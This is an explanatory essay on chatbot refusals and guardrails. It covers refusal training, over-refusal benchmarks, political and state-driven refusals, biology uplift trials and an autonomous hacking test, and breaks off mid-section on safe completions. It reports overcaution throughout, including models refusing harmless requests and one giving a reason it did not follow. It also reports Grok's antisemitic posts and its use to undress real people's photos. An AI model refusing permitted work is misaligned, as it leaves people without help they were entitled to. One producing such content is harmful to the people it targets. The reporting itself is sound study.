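# AI refusals and guardrails: paternalism or necessary protection?

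## How chatbots come to refuse, and how unnecessary refusals are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests but refuse some, in whole or in part. Refusals are the most visible kind of guardrail, a measure that limits what an AI system will say or do. Developers can train guardrails into the model or add them around it. They say guardrails prevent misuse and protect vulnerable people. Critics say the systems refuse too much and lecture adults as if they were children.

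Some of the refusals that critics cite are hard to defend. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refusing to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) documents that Llama 2, a Meta model, answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs. In February 2024, Brain, an art studio in Los Angeles, satirized such refusals with Goody-2, a chatbot that refused every request and gave an ethical reason each time. It would not explain why the sky is blue, because someone might then stare at the sun, according to a Wired article quoted in Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots*. Mike Lacher, one of its two makers, told TechCrunch that AI companies were putting great emphasis on "responsibility"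 and that this was difficult to balance with usefulness, according to Slashdot's *Pranksters Mock AI-Safety Guardrails with New Chatbot 'Goody-2'*.

Complaints about paternalism lump together refusals made for different reasons. A developer may want to avoid giving offence or taking a political side, as when a model won't joke about a religion. It may want to protect third parties, as when a model won't help someone culture a dangerous virus. Or it may want to protect the user, as when a model won't give advice on extreme fasting. Only refusals meant to protect the user are paternalistic in the strict sense of restricting a person's choices for that person's own good. The people a virus might infect never chose the risk, so the argument that adults should decide for themselves doesn't apply to refusals meant to protect them. Many refusals serve more than one of these purposes. A question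 about a lethal dose could come from someone in despair, a poisoner or a crime novelist, and the developer usually can't tell which.

### From written rules to a refusal

Refusals start with developers writing down what their models should and should not help with. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a Usage Policy. These documents affect a model's behaviour only through training.

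Without that training a model will help with nearly anything. Mistral AI's 7B model of 2023 was close to this state. Röttger and colleagues found that it complied with even the most unsafe of their test prompts, and after they shared the results the company added a note calling the model intentionally unmoderated. To produce refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters until a refusal becomes the likely reply. Training on refusals alone would spoil the model for everything else, so developers mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

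L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the wanted reply, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A larger α makes the model harder to misuse but less reliable on ordinary tasks. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check scores the model's replies and training favours those that pass. They can also reward safe completions, which help as far as the safety rules allow, instead of flat refusals.

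Other guardrails are outside the model's parameters. A system prompt, for example, gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and even a short one can change the model's behaviour considerably. When Cui and colleagues used one to tell GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, the model rejected around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more harmless ones.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them, so a user may get a refusal to something the main model would have answered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a combination of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model can apply a more conservative boundary to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. *Behold Mythos!* describes an arrangement known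 as a fallback, in which Claude Fable 5 can hand a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

### Why harmless requests get caught

Over-refusal, also called false refusal, is when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. Röttger and colleagues attributed it to overfitting on words, meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words and phrases, regardless of what the sentence meant. Xue and colleagues traced how that could happen.

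Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. The deception is harmful, but the request also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product". Training teaches the model to associate refusal with the whole text, including these phrases, which they call refusal triggers. The model may then refuse a later user who wants help creating an honest video.

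To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training requests and keep the rest. "Break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became a request to access a filing cabinet legally and securely. They then gave the cleaned requests to a version of Llama 3 that normally refuses very little. It refused 3.63% of them before refusal training, all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71.37% after training on a mix that gave harmless examples most of the weight (α = 0.2). That last figure fell to 45.38% with looser rewordings that dropped several of the original details. In a related test, the harmless requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

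If the mechanism is right, the remedy is to train the model on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples and compared the result with training on about 22,000 generic harmless ones. The Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a collection of school mathematics problems after training on the generic set, but only 0.99% after training on the matched set. However, the share of harmful requests that it failed to refuse in one test set rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The models were small, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial chatbots. The experiment is still good evidence that over-refusal depends on which harmless examples a model sees in training, and not simply on how many.

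### Measuring both kinds of error

Evaluating a guardrail takes two numbers:

- Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt), the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.
- Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt), the share of harmful prompts that get unsafe help.

Goody-2, which refuses every request, would score 100% on over-refusal and 0% on harmful compliance, so neither number means much alone. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* reports both measures inverted, as the share of replies that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests the model fulfils.

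Ordinary requests taken at random almost never provoke a refusal, so researchers have to write harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, the first dedicated test suite, has 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a second meaning, such as "execute a plan". Others involve figures of speech, violence inside video games, definitions, historical events, or private facts about fictional characters. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, most of them made by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person.

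Its first scores are out of date, but they show the kind of refusals people were complaining about. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used dangerous words in a safe setting, including a question about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. Meta removed the system prompt after this and other criticism, and without it full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly when they asked about a fictional character's private data.

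OR-Bench automated the writing and checking of test prompts. Cui and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) with few safety restrictions, to generate 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each prompt into five versions that ought to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, which left 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of these are actually toxic. They also built a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and a set of 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%.

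These suites are now largely too easy for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found that the classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, meaning that they could barely distinguish one model from another.

### Does refusing more buy safety?

Cui and colleagues thought over-refusal was mostly a side effect of blocking harmful requests. If they are right, the argument is about how much over-refusal to accept. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Refusals on the hard set of harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic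 prompts.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Those two models fit the idea of a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%).

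Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Cui and colleagues compared refusals of harmless prompts with refusals of harmful ones. A model that tends to refuse will score high on both, so a strong correlation is roughly what one would expect. Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusals with unsafe answers, and they allowed for replies that are neither. A model that responds to a hateful prompt by correcting its premise, for example, has neither refused nor done harm. Only Cui and colleagues' measure would count that reply against the model's safety.

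The models differ too. OR-Bench covered GPT, Claude and Gemini, while the audit excluded proprietary systems and included smaller regional ones. Airavata strongly affects the audit's result, because a single extreme case can greatly change the kind of correlation that Al Hasan and Biswas used. Without Airavata, their published figures give a correlation of roughly −0.4. Keeping all 21 models but using a rank correlation, as OR-Bench did, gives about −0.3. Neither figure is firm with so few models, but both suggest a mild trade-off, whereas the headline number suggests none.

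Qwen-2.5-7B is better evidence than any of these coefficients, since one model that does well on both measures shows that a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. However, the harmful prompts were mostly blunt requests, not jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's guardrails). The AI judges that scored the answers also agreed poorly on what counts as harmful compliance (a correlation of 0.356), though they agreed closely on what counts as a refusal (0.990).

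The audit also bears on whether developers have fixed the problem. Meta reported fewer false refusals after Llama 2, and Cui and colleagues' results agreed. Al Hasan and Biswas's over-refusal rates for the smaller Llama models mostly agree as well:

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% |
| XSTest | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% |
| OR-Bench | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% |
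| ToxiGen | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the refusal rate fell on three tests but rose on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. So Meta's claim generally holds, except when the prompt names a group of people.

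### The same test in biology

General test suites may soon stop showing differences between models, but specialised ones still show them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. (An unrelated benchmark from the EACL 2026 conference has the same name.) The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and within a set the task stays the same while the target changes. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. The paper labels these levels benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Each model received every prompt five times.

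Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Kimi's high rate is a poor measure of its safety because it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its refusals are almost no evidence of risk. Weidener and colleagues account for this with Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

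What counts as a correct detection is less settled than it sounds. In the abstract and most of the paper, J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* project page instead starts from the refusal rate on 15 separate, plainly dangerous prompts. The paper gives both versions:

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly dangerous refused | J, dual-use version | J, dangerous version |
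|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

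Gemini scores close to the top on one version of J and poorly on the other. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose; for example, a protein that binds a toxin could be part of a treatment. Anyone who thinks a model should help with that work will see Gemini's 17% as good judgement and Claude's 100% as over-refusal. Choosing a version of J therefore means taking a side on whether models should help, which statistics can't settle.

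Grok leads on either version, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 also looks bad on either version, because benign refusals more than doubled while detection was already at 100% and could not improve. Of all the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think suggests a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. Their figures cover Anthropic's service as customers use it, including any filters, so they can't be used to work out how many of the refusals came from the model itself.

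Developers' own reports in 2026 also suggest that over-refusal has declined in everyday conversation but persists in technical fields. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

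### Why an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people

Even a very good classifier will block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests blocked: 95% of 100 = 95.
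- Harmless requests blocked: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999.
- Share of blocks that are mistakes: 9,999 ÷ 10,094, or about 99%.

A critic can accurately say that 99% of blocked requests were innocent, and the developer can reply, just as accurately, that only 1% of innocent requests were blocked. Even if that false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about 91% of blocked requests would still be innocent.

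Suppose the developer adds a safety margin by making the classifier stricter, so that it catches 98 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It now blocks 29,997 harmless requests. That is 19,998 more than before, or 6,666 for each of the three additional harmful requests it catches. This trade-off would be absurd if the three requests were for rude jokes, but it might be worthwhile if one of them was for help with a pandemic virus.

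## Refusals on politics and offensive speech

### Gemini and the charge of "woke AI"

In February 2024 Google added a feature for creating images of people to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon posted pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black men, a woman as Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often blocked requests for images of white people, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

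Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts as sensitive. Only the second fault is over-refusal. In the first, Gemini gave users something other than what they had asked for. Google had a reason for the tuning, since critics had faulted earlier image generators for showing mostly white people in professional roles and for stereotyping Black people, as Semafor pointed out.

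Gemini's text answers also drew criticism. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Lummis (2024), the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance cited users' reports that Gemini would not acknowledge Hamas's designation as a terrorist organisation. It had also declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm. The senators complained that Google had publicly explained Gemini's images but not its text answers.

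The strongest conservative charge is unequal treatment. A company that declines every joke about religion at least applies one rule to everybody, whereas Gemini would draw some groups and not others, and users couldn't see the rule. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases". He added that this was unintentional and that rival chatbots, including Musk's Grok, also gave answers that seemed far left. Critics can fairly reply that an unintended bias is harder to catch, especially if the people who write the rules and grade the answers share it.

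There was some evidence of unequal treatment beyond Google. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, asked six chatbots to argue both sides of disputes such as whether transgender women should compete in women's tournaments. The chatbots would generally argue one side but not the other, though the researchers called this evidence anecdotal.

### The US government as a customer

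On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites the altered historical figures without naming Google. It also cites a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people, and another that advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

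Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can therefore meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the model. The order covers only what the government buys and advises restraint in regulating models sold to other buyers.

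The order's idea of neutrality is disputed. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma and lists systemic racism among its concepts. But a neutral chatbot would be expected to present both sides of the debate over whether systemic racism exists in the United States.

The White House budget office set out the detailed requirements in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to obtain from vendors an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

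The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, called the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mostly requires disclosure. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Individual agencies can be stricter. The Department of Energy, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), adds a mandatory clause to covered contracts, calls for bias testing, and warns that a breach may end the contract.

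The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further in a draft contract clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, that would have overridden many refusals unrelated to politics. The law firm Baker Botts argued that developers train some refusals because the model can't answer reliably, so removing them could break the rule on truthfulness.

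GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June after objections from industry, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). However, the new draft tightened the neutrality rule. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complies, whereas the March version required only commercial efforts. Pullin and her co-authors advised contractors to record cases in which a model declines a government query, since those records could help them in a dispute.

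### Musk's alternative

Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" over the Gemini images, the Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. He had argued since 2022 that training an AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie. His company, xAI, offered Grok as the alternative and wrote his view into its system prompt. In early July 2025, the published prompt included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

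Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) reviewed eight AI developers for The Future of Free Speech and found that xAI was the only one without a policy on hate speech or disinformation. xAI instead warned users in its terms of service that they might encounter coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence.

On 8 July 2025 Grok published a series of antisemitic posts on X, Musk's social network, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had restored outdated instructions and led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Those instructions had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

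Critics took the episode as proof that the guardrails Musk derided had been preventing a real problem. xAI's explanation partly supports them, since the company admitted that the instructions contributed. But an instruction to be provocative changes what the model says unprompted as well as reducing refusals. A developer can make a chatbot answer more questions without giving it that instruction, so the July posts are better evidence against xAI's method than against refusing less.

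A different kind of failure occurred in January 2026, when people used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in bikinis. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Musk replied that critics wanted an excuse for censorship, and that anyone who made illegal material with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then restricted its image tools to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Both countries had restored access by early February.

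Musk's censorship argument is weak here because the people in the photographs were third parties who had not consented. Punishing users afterwards might deter some of them, but by then the picture already exists and may have spread.

Grok remained among the most permissive chatbots on politics in 2026, though it had guardrails elsewhere. In the Oversight Board's March tests, Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and poem requested but refused 73% of requests to justify or satirise violence against political leaders and institutions. Grok 4.20 also refused most of the dual-use prompts in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test.

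### OpenAI and "intellectual freedom"

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its sample conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and OpenAI preferred a reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs over one that stood by the scientific consensus. In February 2025 the company replaced the rule with a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that models should default to objectivity, explore any topic from any perspective and offer criticism when appropriate. A model following the new section would tell the user that the Earth is round.

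The February revision also committed OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", under which "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model would cause significant harm. It still forbade instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the principle with a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer starts with the plan. An answer that first raises ethical questions about selling tobacco breaks the rules even though it isn't a refusal, so the principle also addresses the complaint about lecturing.

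Later versions kept this approach. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) makes as many rules as possible into defaults that a user can override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a request for a comic insult normally outweighs the default against abusive language. Rules against catastrophic or direct physical harm can't be overridden, and OpenAI has since added stricter rules for users under 18.

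The February revision appeared about three weeks after Trump returned to office, so some observers read it as an accommodation to his administration. OpenAI denied this and said it had long believed in giving users more control. The denial has some support, since the first version had already asked models not to push their views, and OpenAI attributed changes to public feedback and pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

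The other reading has support in the Model Spec itself. One of its three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which the October edition explains as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A hostile government could plausibly cause both. The two readings could also both be true, because a company can adopt a rule it believes in when doing so is most useful. No public evidence shows how much each motive mattered.

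### Are chatbots refusing less?

The Future of Free Speech has measured political refusals twice. In February 2024, the six chatbots it tested refused more than 40% of its prompts, which asked for arguments or Facebook posts on controversial subjects. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors gave 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, or 512 in all. The subjects included the origin of COVID-19, responsibility for the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

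The table shows the share of prompts that each model accepted. The last column gives the result for an earlier model from the same company, where the researchers had one.

| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All 64 prompts | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | n/a |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | n/a |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | n/a |
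| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75% | 40% | 53% | n/a |

Google's and Anthropic's acceptance rates roughly doubled. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had added prompts since 2024 and submitted each prompt only once per model, although a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Still, changes this large are unlikely to come from the method alone.

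All six American and French models would explain the arguments for any position on the list. The only requests they refused were for Facebook posts. Those refusals are hard to call paternalism, because a post is unlikely to harm the user who asked for it. The developer is more likely worried about propaganda or its own reputation.

The researchers also ranked the models on "free-speech culture", which covered company policies, transparency and openness as well as answers to prompts. Grok 4 came first and the two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, came last. They rated none of the models excellent. The ranking doesn't always match the prompt results. For example, DeepSeek ranked below Claude but accepted more of the prompts.

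A larger experiment found that refusal rates also varied with the government being criticized. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded through a trust Meta set up, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The tests covered five places that permit criticism of the authorities (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) and five that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). Asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

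The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals rose from 16% for permissive places to 59% for restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0% to 30%. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often (23% and 24%), while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't critique him "or any other political leader" for use in a protest. But it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, so it did not follow the rule it had given as its reason.

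The 14% and 34% figures come from only two prompt templates, which the Board repeated for 40 leaders and institutions. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but the confidence interval ran from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and used only English, so ordinary chatbot users may get different results.

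The Board said it couldn't determine the cause. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Taiwan permits criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, against 7.5% for the other four permissive places, which suggests that local law isn't the whole explanation. Developers may have taught the model to avoid subjects that seem tense, wherever they arise. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places.

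### Company caution and state censorship

Critics sometimes call all of these refusals censorship. Chinese chatbots are a useful test of that comparison because the state requires their developers to restrict what the chatbots say about politics. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers should test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

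Refusal rates alone don't reveal this pressure. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 each accepted 51 of the 64 prompts in the 2025 test by Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors. But GPT-5 refused only requests for Facebook posts, and would still explain the positions it wouldn't help to promote. DeepSeek also refused to set out some of the arguments. Every argument that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused to give concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Xi's consolidation of power.

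State influence may also show in the answers a model does give. When the Oversight Board asked for opinions on China's leaders and institutions, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's usable answers were favourable. DeepSeek-R1's answers were favourable 84% of the time for China and 2% for Turkey. The Board didn't establish why. A user who gets a confident answer has less reason to suspect a restriction than one who gets a refusal.

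A company's caution can have the same result for users as a state's order. Claude Sonnet 4 may refuse to write a flyer against Xi for someone in Brisbane and give a misleading reason, though no law there forbids the flyer. Users also seldom learn who set the limit, whether it comes from company policy or state censorship.

Company refusals differ from state-mandated ones mainly in how easily people can get around them or have them changed. A user whom Claude turns away can try Grok, and Anthropic became much more permissive within two years. A Chinese standard applies to every company it covers, and it protects the government behind it from criticism. The distinction is less clear once a government sets conditions on refusals. GSA's March draft would have forbidden refusals where the Chinese standard demands them, and either way officials would have decided what a chatbot may decline. But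 the American clause would have covered only government contracts, so a company could have kept its policy by giving up the sale.

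## Refusals on dangerous biology and cybersecurity

When a model refuses to help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a company's network, the refusal is meant to protect people outside the conversation. It is justified only if it makes those people safer, and sceptics doubt that it does, because textbooks, research papers and hacking tools are already online. Whether the sceptics are right depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available sources provide. If uplift is close to zero, refusals inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

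### What AI adds to the internet

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift, which took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 people used the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a type used to deliver gene therapies.

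The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did all three. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

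With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but a modest benefit remains possible. Trained people, who can spot a model's mistakes, might gain more. The researchers used the models without safety classifiers, so those guardrails can't explain the low success rate.

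Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants who did the coding tasks, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

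AI made no clear difference on one virology task, for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants didn't have to find the paper themselves. If so, part of the uplift from AI comes from locating and selecting information, and a novice won't necessarily find something just because it is online. The result is uncertain, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

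The two studies are compatible if the models of 2025 could supply knowledge but not practical skill. The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because they tested planning and information-gathering with much older models. The 2025 results may also no longer hold for newer models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The announcement doesn't include the test results behind that judgement.

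### When the model can do the hacking

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out an attack, not just explain one, so the comparison with a web search is less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

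Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, which OpenAI gives to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

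The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test therefore shows how much hacking ability the safeguards have to restrain, but not how effective the safeguards are.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that, in a test, the model's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in the test, so it shows only that they work against an attacker who asks openly.

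### Safe completions

A developer that wants to withhold dangerous details doesn't have to refuse outright. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The new method judges the answer:

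reward = helpfulness × safety

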